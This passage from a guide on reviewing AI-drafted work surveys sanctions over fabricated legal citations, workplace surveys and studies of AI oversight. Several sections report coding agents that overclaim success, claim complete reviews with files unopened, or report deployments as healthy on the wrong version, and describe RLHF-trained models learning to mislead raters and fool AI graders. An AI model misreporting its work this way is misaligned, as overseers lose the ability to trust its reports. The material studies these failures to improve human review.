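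The magistrate judge treated the leftover text as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned his duty to review what went out under his signature. She did not recommend sanctions for using AI. In September 2025 the court imposed a financial penalty on him and his client together and referred him to a disciplinary committee. It added fee sanctions in June 2026 after further motions, many of which cited invented cases.

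Lawyers from outside a district often work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to that court who also signs or files the papers. Local counsel's position is close to that of an approver who did not produce the work. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a brief cited authorities that an AI system had made up. Local counsel told the judge he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

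The judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken the rules of professional conduct and imposed $3,000 sanctions on all but local counsel. Local counsel could have asked for copies of the cited cases along with the brief, which would have let him check a sample even in a short time. If there was no time for that, his remaining choices were to seek a later deadline or refuse to file.

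### When the recipient has to do the checking

If the sender does not check AI-drafted text, the job usually falls to a colleague or customer. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees in July and August 2026 for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* An optional question asked what they considered good and bad practice when a co-worker used AI on work that reached them, and 991 gave answers the researchers could classify.

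Of these, 63.6% said that the sender should read and verify the work first, and 21.8% said that the sender should understand it well enough to explain and answer for it. Some (18.9%) said that skipping checks passes work on to the recipient, who then has to verify the claims, cut the length or redo the task. One employee called it "sloppy and lazy" to paste an unchecked AI answer into a customer's email.

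Choudhuri and colleagues cite a separate survey in which 38% of American desk workers said they had received poor AI-generated work from others. Those workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

Some senders try to solve the problem with a label such as "AI-generated, please verify". Fourteen people, or 1.4%, objected to this. By adding the label, the sender admits to not having checked the text and asks the recipient to do it instead. One person wrote, "It's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" and saw no reason to proofread something the sender had not.

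The survey had no question about labels, so that percentage shows how many people raised the subject themselves, not how many would object if asked. The same applies to the larger figures. The respondents also came from a single company that sells AI products, and only about a tenth of those invited took part.

Other respondents wanted fuller and more useful disclosure. Forty-eight said the sender should state which claims and sources they had checked and what remained open. Seventeen accepted rough AI output if the sender was clear about its status and purpose. For example, a sender could write, "I checked the sales figures against the ledger. The market estimates are unchecked, and I'll confirm them by Thursday." A colleague then knows what she can rely on, and the sender remains responsible for the outstanding work. But 50 people rejected special disclosure or reversed the obligation,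 some because they thought AI use had become too ordinary to mention.

Seventy-six recipients treated stock phrases and formatting as signs that nobody had reviewed the text, while some others warned that a polished draft might not have been reviewed either. Removing stock phrases therefore makes a draft more convincing but no more accurate, so a reviewer who edits only for tone can leave the recipient worse off.

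A colleague who receives a doubtful draft can at least open the same files as the sender. A customer who reads in an email that section 6 entitles her to a free month may have no way to check the fault log, the refund record or what the employee had authority to offer, so adding "please verify" would not help her.

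## What the AI system's own account tells a reviewer

Unlike a company's customer, a reviewer can usually check the records, but if she is short of time, she may read only the agent's summary of what it did. The one-line summary of the payment function described earlier was that it retried "safely", but the function could charge a customer twice.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and flagged only 406 (1.7%) as badly mismatched with the code.

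The figure is low largely because of how they measured it. Their score is based on the length of the description relative to the size of the change, whether the agent edited the types of file mentioned, and whether the wording suits the kind of task. It doesn't measure whether the code works as described. A description of the payment function that mentioned safe retries and two new tests would probably have scored well, because the agent did write a retry function and two tests.

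The score was also imperfect at the narrower task of detecting mismatches. On 600 pull requests that two researchers had labelled by hand, it detected 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not clear mismatches.

Gong and colleagues sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, it was generic or placeholder text. The share of pull requests flagged ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Projects accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's flagged pull requests, so some of these may have been abandoned drafts. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for leftover phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

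Across all five agents, projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Crude mismatches therefore seem to be rare, and many never reach release. A description that names the right files but misstates what the code does is a greater risk for a reviewer.

### Claims that the work is finished

Researchers find many more false statements when they compare an agent's claims with its logs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had given to developers, drawn from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations that developers of public projects chose to share. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of what the agent had done up to then, and a second verified the result. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the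 record supported.

Yang and colleagues say this describes their sample and is not an estimate for all agents' reports. Not every false claim would have mattered. One report got a count wrong, for example, but its comparison of two directories was still usable.

To find out what agents get wrong, the researchers also studied 339 claims that agents had corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done real work. One agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes, which speed up searches. It reported "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, but its code stopped early if a table already had the new kind of key, so such a table could be left without its indexes. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the previous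 version.

A reviewer who asked whether the checks had passed would have got a truthful yes in both cases. She would have needed to ask which conditions the tests covered and which version the health check had run on. Users noticed all of these errors, so the mix may be different among errors that nobody caught.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test of honesty. They asked 12 AI models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's log, and an AI judge compared the final report with the list of opened files.

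| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and four-fifths of the reports from those runs were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. If a reviewer had set aside the 152 reports that admitted a gap and assumed that the agent had opened every file in the other 988 runs, she would have been right 37% of the time.

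Everyday rates may well be lower. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks on a Claude model, which could have affected the comparison between companies.

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so an honest report doesn't mean the review was thorough, but it does tell the reader there is more to check. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents to order, also suggests that admissions are more reliable than claims of success. Nine final reports, all claiming completion, went beyond what the logs supported. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program without having run its final version. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs.

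Based on this small sample, a reviewer can usually believe an agent that says a job is unfinished. If it says something works, she should ask for the test output and check that it came from the version she is about to approve.

Developers have begun to report the problem themselves in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. When the researchers required six models to use subagents, the models more often opened every file. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not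 disclose the gap.

### Why training can reward a convincing report

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A rater who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one rates both equally. Training can then raise the model's ratings by making its answers more convincing, without making more of them correct.

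Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made the models better at persuading people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems. The models are now several generations old, and people with more time might have caught more errors, but many reviewers also have only a few minutes.

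More recent evidence suggests that later models have the same problem. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by o3, a model from 2025, on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In Smyth and colleagues' tests of the later GPT-5.6 models, 94% of incomplete reviews were misleading. The tests included no version of these models without the training, so it may have helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

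An automated grader can be fooled in a similar way. Yang and colleagues describe an AI system that was trained to predict what an agent's tools would return and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. An AI judge then scored it higher, though its predictions had not become more accurate. Some judges are harder to fool. Yang and colleagues cite another test in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

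Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes false claims of completion, and they offer a second explanation that does not depend on a grader being fooled. If training tasks are easy enough that the model always finishes them, doing the work and claiming to have done it always earn the same reward. The model therefore never learns to distinguish the two, and this becomes apparent only when a task is so long and tedious that claiming to have finished is easier than finishing.

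Training can also reward answers for being easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained one model to write correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, would accept. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, and used its attempts to make the verifier harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the first model's solutions, though nobody had trained the model on their judgments.

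The same people became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. Making answers easier to check therefore helps when a model is trained to give correct answers, but offers less protection against one that has learned to deceive. The method also depends on knowing the correct answer during training, which is easy for school mathematics but much harder for a customer email or a change to a large billing system.

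### What to show a reviewer

An organisation that buys an AI system can often choose how much of the system's reasoning its reviewers see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's AI system were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Some people saw only the search results and quotations, some also saw the reasoning and verdict, and others worked without help. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about 60% of them.

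In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two other kinds of help on 122 questions that an OpenAI model was unsure about. The questions ranged from general knowledge to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI system. One group saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the model split each question into subtasks, asked people to do the ones it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer.

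| Study and form of help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: no help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Xu and colleagues: no help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Jain and colleagues report that accuracy fell significantly when people saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning. The "about 45%" is an estimate based on the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

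The evidence alone made people more accurate when the AI was right, and did not make them significantly better or worse when it was wrong. Compared with evidence alone, the full verdict raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the verdict produces more correct judgments overall only if the AI is right about three-quarters of the time or more. Many systems are right more often than that, but companies ask people to review the work in order to catch the AI's errors, and the verdict makes reviewers worse at catching them. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not remove this harm.

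Showing evidence helped at first, but quotations made no significant difference in a later round with more practised raters. Showing everything, including the AI's stated confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company that tests a review screen on new staff should therefore test it again a few months later.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, two suggested answers clearly helped people only when the model's own answer was right. The smaller gain when it was wrong could have been chance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, and those who did were right in 22.0% of cases, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected the suggestions. This is automation bias again, even though seeing a second answer should have reminded people that the first might be wrong.

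Subtasks made no significant difference to accuracy in either case. It is hard to say why, partly because the paper is inconsistent about what people saw. According to its analysis, they answered without seeing the model's answers, but according to its description of the screen, those answers were displayed. In one failure, the question was whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, and the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about the suspicious behaviour. A reviewer who works through an agent's own checklist can likewise answer every question correctly and still miss a problem that the checklist doesn't cover.

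The participants in both studies were online workers answering questions mostly outside their own fields, so the percentages won't carry over to a software team. But the results support the earlier advice to form a view first, which here means reading the test output, changed records or quoted source before the agent's conclusion.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both companies ask for honest reports in them. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made. Anthropic also asks Claude to keep its work legible to people. Because Claude works so fast, it may have to take active steps to let people oversee its work.

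The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to mislead users and to express uncertainty when it could affect a decision. A model that is falling short of the request should say so, and should not pass off weaker work as its best. When a model acts on someone's behalf, it should limit side effects and tell the user about them.

These documents set aims that the Claude and GPT models in Smyth and colleagues' tests often failed to meet, so a reviewer can't treat either document as evidence that a particular report is honest. A company can still borrow from both to give its agents more specific instructions than "be honest".

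### A hand-over note for a customer database

Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should name the version it concerns, the conditions in which the agent checked it, the supporting record and anything still unverified. They have not tested whether this improves reviewers' decisions. The proposal would at least have exposed the "deployed and healthy" report, because the version in the health check would not have matched the fix.

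A hand-over note can put this into practice. Suppose the billing company wants staff to be able to pause a customer's automatic payments until a chosen date. Until now, they have typed requests like "autopay off until 30 November" into the customer's account notes and switched the payments off by hand. An agent makes the change and supplies this note:

> Version 8f3c adds a column called `autopay_paused_until` to the customer table, and the nightly payment job now skips any customer whose pause has not ended. On the test copy, the change filled the column for 312 of 48,210 customers, using their account notes. It has not run on the live database. No test has covered how long the live table stays locked during the change, the payment job on the day a pause ends, or a second run of the change on a table that already has the column. The change uses 31 December 2026 for the 41 notes that give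 no end date, and it treats a pause as including its end date. Both choices are guesses. Undoing the change starts with restoring the previous payment job, because the new one needs the column. The next steps are to export the column, which keeps any pauses that staff have entered since release, and then to run `undo_autopay_pause.sql`. The undo script has run once, on the test copy.

The reviewer can check much of this without trusting the agent:

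| Item | Independent check |
|---|---|
| What changed | Run version 8f3c on a fresh copy of the database and compare every table with the original. |
| Not tested | Run the missing tests, starting with the payment job on the last day of a pause. |
| Guesses | Read the 41 notes and ask the billing manager whether a pause should include its end date. |
| How to undo it | Follow the instructions on the fresh copy and compare the result with the original again. |

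The first check is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on what the agent reported. If the change also altered 200 email addresses, the comparison will reveal it. The undo check can show that the database returns to its earlier state, but restoring the table won't refund a customer the job has already charged during her pause.

A reviewer can't tell from the note alone whether the agent listed every guess and every missing test. An agent that treats a guess as fact will leave it out. To look for missing tests that the agent didn't list, the reviewer can compare the note with her own list of ways the change could do harm, written before she read the note. Her list might include a customer with two accounts, only one of which has a note on it.

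She can check a sample of the guesses. The note implies that 271 customers had a clear end date, so she picks 30 of them at random and compares each date with the customer's account notes. If the agent misread a tenth of the 271, there is less than a 5% chance that all 30 will look right. If it misread only one, she will probably miss it, and the company may charge that customer on a day when staff had promised it would take nothing.

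## Deciding what a person must read and what may pass on automated checks

Checking 30 of the 271 dates leaves 241 unread, which is sensible if a wrong date is unlikely and easy to correct. An organisation faces the same choice with every change, email and report, and can estimate when reading one is worth the time.

### When reading pays for itself

The estimate needs four quantities:

- *q*, the chance that a serious error remains after the automated checks
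- *c*, the chance that the reader catches it
- *L*, the hours it costs if it escapes
- *t*, the hours the reading takes

Suppose an item contains an error with probability *q*, and a person who spends *t* hours reading it catches the error with probability *c*. Let *L* be the extra hours lost when an error is found late, not counting the repair that someone has to make in either case. If nobody reads the item, the average loss is *q* × *L* hours. If somebody does, the average total is *t* + *q* × (1 − *c*) × *L* hours, including the time spent reading. Reading therefore saves time when *q* × *c* × *L* is greater than *t*.

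Suppose a change to the late-fee code takes half an hour to read. Suppose also that 2% of such changes still contain a serious error after automated checks, that the reader catches half of those errors, and that each one missed takes 100 hours of refunds, emails and repairs to put right. Reading the change then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 hour on average, so it is worth the half hour. If the change only rewords a help page and a mistake takes one hour to fix, the same half hour of reading saves an average of 36 seconds.

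Reading breaks even when the error rate is *t* ÷ (*c* × *L*), where *t* is the time spent checking, *c* is the share of errors the reader catches, and *L* is the time lost when an error gets through. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a brief with nine financial figures. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, and a wrong figure that reaches the client wastes ten hours. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average if more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of briefs contain an error. This assumes that checking finds every error. If the reader catches only half, the break-even rate doubles to 9%, and between those two rates the company would gain more from improving the reading than from requiring it.

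### Checking one figure or all nine

Lijo used this task to test an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and some contained one planted error, such as an earlier period's figure or two swapped digits. The reviewer could check a figure only by looking up a line in the company's accounts, so Lijo could count its checks.

The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. A single lookup caught so many because the reviewer chose to check the incorrect figure about twice as often as it would have by chance.

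On these results, checking the most suspicious figure is worthwhile once 3 ÷ (0.32 × 600) = 1.6% of briefs contain an error. Checking all nine figures takes another 24 minutes and catches another 68% of faulty briefs, which is worthwhile only if more than 5.9% of briefs contain an error. If 3% do, the best policy is to check only the most suspicious figure. A company that considers only a full reading or none would miss that option. The catch rates are rough because each comes from 25 faulty briefs.

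When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of its reviews. It switched from one to the other at an error rate between 2% and 5%, close to the break-even rate that its instructions implied.

False reassurance did more damage. Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when 30% did. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

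This was a small test of one model on one kind of task, and it gives no direct evidence about people. The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than natural ones. Lijo meant to compare the two, but the model that drafted briefs for that comparison made no mistakes in 140 of them.

### How long to keep reading

Lijo also models mathematically how long a reader should look for errors. If an item contains an error, the model assumes that she takes five minutes on average to find it, and that her chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long she has looked. An error takes up 600 minutes if it escapes and ten if she catches it. Another minute of reading stops being worthwhile once the chance that an unfound error remains falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%.

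She should read for about 12 minutes if 10% of items contain an error, and for less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, 0.85% of items go out with an error. A better AI system therefore makes her faster without reducing the errors that customers receive, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and she stops reading. Customers would receive fewer errors if errors were easier to find. If sources and tests halved her average search time, the share of items that go out with an error would also halve, to 0.42%.

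A reviewer loses more time by trusting the AI too much than by trusting it too little. In the model, if she believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value, she wastes up to 33.5 minutes per item, including the time lost to errors she misses. If she believes it is ten times the true value, she wastes seven minutes. An organisation that has to guess the error rate should therefore guess high. The model assumes at most one error per item and no false alarms, and nobody has tested its predictions on human reviewers.

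### Where the rule gives bad answers

The rule uses average losses, which can hide the risk of a disaster. A one-in-100 chance of losing ten hours and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing 10,000 hours both average out to a loss of six minutes, so the rule treats them the same. A company can absorb an occasional ten-hour loss, but losing 10,000 hours, more than five people's work for a year, could put it out of business. If one error could do that much harm, the company should limit the damage such an error can do, however small the average loss is.

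The rule also goes wrong if *L* counts only the company's own hours. Refunding a double charge may take an employee 15 minutes, but the customer may go overdrawn, pay a bank fee and miss her rent. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, reports a much worse case at Instagram, where a bug let people take over prominent accounts, including Barack Obama's. Unnamed engineers at its owner, Meta, blamed code that AI had written and reviewed, along with layoffs and staff transfers out of the teams that protect users. Their claims don't show how much each cause contributed, but leaving the account holders out of *L* would have missed most of the harm.

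Often nobody knows the true error rate, *q*. A company can estimate it by auditing finished work, but a short run of clean audits is weak evidence. The chance that *k* audited items are all clean is (1 − *q*) to the power *k*, which falls below 5% when *k* reaches about 3 ÷ *q*. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.5%, a company needs about 67 audits in a row without an error. For 0.85% it needs 352, and for one in 100,000 it needs about 300,000, so a good record can't justify skipping a check on work where an error would be catastrophic. If the auditors catch only half the errors, the company needs about twice as many audits.

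Lijo's 140 briefs contained no errors, which put the error rate below 2.1%, so at those prices the company could have skipped the review. In a separate comparison, having one model draft the brief and Sonnet review it cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write it alone, and neither method let an error through. The result applies only to that model and that kind of brief, so a company that changes its AI system has to start counting errors again.

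### Sorting work by what an error would do

Few teams will estimate four quantities for every change. They can sort work in advance by how severe an error would be, whether they could undo it, and how soon they would notice. The billing company might use these classes:

| What an error would be like | Example | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, easy to undo and quick to show | A new button colour on the staff dashboard | Automated checks, with a person reading a random sample |
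| Costly, but easy to undo and quick to show | A redesigned online invoice page | Automated checks and a gradual release, with a person reading the request, the tests and anything the checks flag |
| Costly and slow to show | The late-fee calculation | A person traces how the code could overcharge someone |
| Severe and impossible to undo | The monthly payments to suppliers | Two people check the payments against the source records, and one of them knows the suppliers |
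| Severe, impossible to undo and too large to check | Permanent deletion of old customer records, with no backup that anyone has tested | Nobody may approve it in this form |

The late-fee code ranks higher than the invoice page because its errors accumulate. A blank invoice page brings complaints within the hour, but a fee that is 20 cents too high may go unnoticed for a year. The company can restore the old code in minutes, but it then has to recalculate every invoice.

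Approving the deletion would give the company almost no assurance, because no reviewer can confirm that tens of thousands of records are all safe to lose. The submitter should instead change the work so that a person can reasonably approve it. She could have the agent hide the records for 90 days before deleting them, and ask a colleague to restore a few from a backup.

A change that looks small can belong in a higher class. If the new button colour comes with an edit to code that the payment page also uses, a mistake could stop customers from paying. Software can detect such edits by checking which files and data a change touches, which is safer than relying on the agent's description.

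### What tests and gradual releases catch

As the payment function showed, a test catches only the failures that a person or AI system thought to look for. But once the company has a test for double charging, the test runs on every later change with almost no extra effort. An hour spent on a good test may therefore protect hundreds of changes, rather than the single change that someone could review in that time.

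In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few customers first and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. If something does, the company rolls back the change by restoring the earlier version. Suppose it has 48,000 customers and the faulty payment function loses the provider's reply in one payment in 50. Releasing it to everyone would double-charge about 960 people, compared with about ten if the company released it to 1% of customers first. A daily comparison of charges with invoices would then reveal the problem before the next stage.

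Rolling back the code would not return those ten people's money or cancel their overdraft fees. The method also works only if a check detects the fault. Without a daily comparison, the company could wait a week, hear of no problems and extend the release to everyone.

A staged release can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, there is only about a 5% chance that it appears among the first 480 customers, but it would affect about five of the full 48,000. A company can send a mass email to 100 customers before the rest, but some work, such as a court brief, can't be released in stages.

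### What AI reviewers add

AI reviewers can look for problems that nobody wrote a test for. Qodo, a company that sells them, reports that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when such tools are on. That figure is evidence that people comment less, not that their comments have become unnecessary.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and two colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from AIDev, the 2025 collection of agents' changes, on which reviewers had left comments but no formal decision. Of the 281 requests reviewed only by AI tools, projects merged 45.2% and abandoned 34.9%. Of the 1,176 reviewed only by people, projects merged 68.4% and abandoned 21.6%.

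These figures don't show that the AI tools reviewed badly. People may have ignored a request because nobody wanted the change, in which case it would have failed whatever the tool wrote. A low merge rate could be a good sign if the reviewer was stopping bad changes.

The researchers think unhelpful comments contributed. They searched the AI comments on 98 abandoned requests for words that suggest an important problem, such as a crash or a security flaw, and checked the matches by hand. In 60.2% of the requests, at most 30% of the comments concerned such a problem. But they did not count comments on merged requests or comments by people, and either might contain as much noise. They also cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI tools. If developers have learned to ignore a reviewer's comments, the real faults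 it reports are likely to go unfixed.

Adding an AI reviewer may not reduce the work left for people. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. They compared 689 project maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who had not, month by month. Adopters went on to handle about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each.

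Part of the increase was temporary. Submissions by people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's, while submissions from automated accounts kept growing. Most of those accounts ran fixed routines, such as updating outside software, rather than AI agents. People also submitted changes with about a third fewer files, which should make them easier to read.

At any given moment, a human-written request that Copilot had reviewed was 4.2% more likely to be merged than one it had not, so reviewed requests were merged slightly faster. Requests from automated accounts were 21.5% less likely to be merged. Faster merging may reflect better feedback or less careful human review. The study measured workload and speed but not how many errors Copilot caught. Maintainers may also have turned Copilot on because they expected more work.

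### AI help for people reviewing court cases

A controlled experiment on court cases gives better evidence that AI can improve human review. In a default judgment, a court rules for the party that sued because the other side has not responded. The Los Angeles court receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for such judgments over consumer debts, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that it should have refused 4% of them. In another part of the audit, 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

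The researchers built an assistant that reads the case file, recommends whether the case meets each legal requirement, and quotes the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students to review the cases and gave some of them the assistant. The students who had it were right 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across the requirements, and took 25.9% less time.

The largest gains came where reviewers had to search many pages for a fact they could recognise on sight. When students checked the balance of the debt at the time the original lender wrote it off, the assistant raised their accuracy from 86% to 95%, and they worked 24% faster. They caught 94% of the cases that claimed too much money, up from 61% without the assistant, though there were only 18 such cases. By the break-even rule, the improvement in both *c* and *t* would make reading worthwhile at about half the previous error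 rate.

The students sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, showing an AI verdict did more harm than good when the AI was right only 60% of the time. This assistant was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, and students could use its quotations to check it quickly.

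Students using the assistant were usually a little more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest that people and the assistant may make different mistakes and so correct each other. The students were new to the task and had ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might rely on the assistant more. An error here harms the debtor, who may lose wages over a debt that the court should have rejected, so a court that counted only its own time would set *L* far too low.

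### When the writer and the checker miss the same things

Two checks are much weaker together if they miss the same errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious error, and each of two AI reviewers misses 20% of them when working alone. The first reviewer misses ten. How many of those escape depends on the second:

| How the second reviewer does on the ten errors the first missed | Errors that escape both |
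|---|---|
| Misses 20%, because its mistakes are independent | 2 |
| Misses 50% | 5 |
| Misses 80% | 8 |
| Misses all of them | 10 |

A person who misses 40% of errors, twice the rate of either AI system, can still be the better second check. If her mistakes are independent of theirs, she would miss only four of every ten errors the first AI system missed, while a second AI reviewer that misses 80% of them would miss eight.

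The difference can change whether a person needs to read the work. *q* is 0.2% if two errors escape and 0.8% if eight do. If a half-hour reading catches half the errors, and catching one saves 200 hours, reading breaks even when *q* is 0.5%. A company that wrongly assumed independence would stop reading work that it should still read.

These miss rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to find. Chowdhury and Ferdous note that AI tools often review code from the same provider's models, but they did not measure whether this led to shared mistakes. Lijo tested the reviewer on planted errors, so the results can't show whether a Claude model overlooks the mistakes Claude models tend to make.

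In the permission-prompt test described earlier, the automated check let through 116 dangerous commands. The human testers stopped six of these, but would have stopped about 16 if they had caught them at the same rate as the rest. The commands the software missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so even a human second check may not be fully independent of the automated one.

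In *Miscellaneous Thoughts About Building Stuff with AI in July 2026* (2026), Brent Ozar advises alternating between different companies' models. One writes the specification, another reviews it, and they keep swapping as the work moves to code. This precaution is sensible, but it is one practitioner's advice and hasn't been tested. Models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text. And if the specification gives the wrong grace period, every model that relies on it can approve the wrong fee.

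### The case for not reading the code

Some people who build AI coding tools have largely stopped reading code line by line. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in January 2026 that Claude opened a browser to test every change he made to the product's website and kept revising until it worked (InfoQ, 2026). He estimated that giving Claude a way to check its work made the result two to three times better. His team still read pull requests, but the code was already in good shape by then.

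By July, Cherny was describing a process in which people read much less. His *Steps of AI Adoption*, as Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, puts Anthropic at step 3 and moving toward step 4. At step 3, automatic reviews and limits on what goes into the agents replace routine supervision, and people intervene only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and people set the overall aims while hundreds or thousands run.

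In *Harness engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo (2026) describes how an OpenAI team built an internal test product of more than a million lines in five months without typing any of the code. The team grew from three engineers to seven. Its coding agent, Codex, reviewed its own changes, asked other agents to review them and kept revising until those agents approved them. People could read pull requests but did not have to.

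Reading every line would have taken much of the team's day. A million lines in five months is more than 9,000 per working day. At the pace allowed in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, reading that many lines would take about 20 hours, which is nearly seven hours a day each for three engineers or about three hours each for seven. The true total would be higher, since the agents must also have written lines that they later replaced.

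The practical argument for relying on automated checks is that people miss many errors even when they read, and their time may do more good spent on tests and instructions that apply to every later change. In *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for companies that use its tools, Anthropic adds that planning and release become bottlenecks as well as review. The flat revert rates at He and colleagues' company also suggest that a firm can cut human review without an obvious drop in quality.

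But Tessl, which sells tools for reviewing agents' code, reports from Lopopolo's account that OpenAI's team came to trust the code "by necessity", when a third engineer joined and pull requests outran the team's capacity to review them. The trust did not come from measuring how many errors escaped. One OpenAI employee gave a similar reason for having a model check another copy's work: "we have really no choice". A shortage of reviewers explains why a team stops reading, but it doesn't show that stopping is safe. The product was also internal, so its errors probably did less harm than errors in a bank's payment system would.

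Some people inside these companies describe the change as a loss. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. He also wrote that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and he no longer knows what he has been doing.

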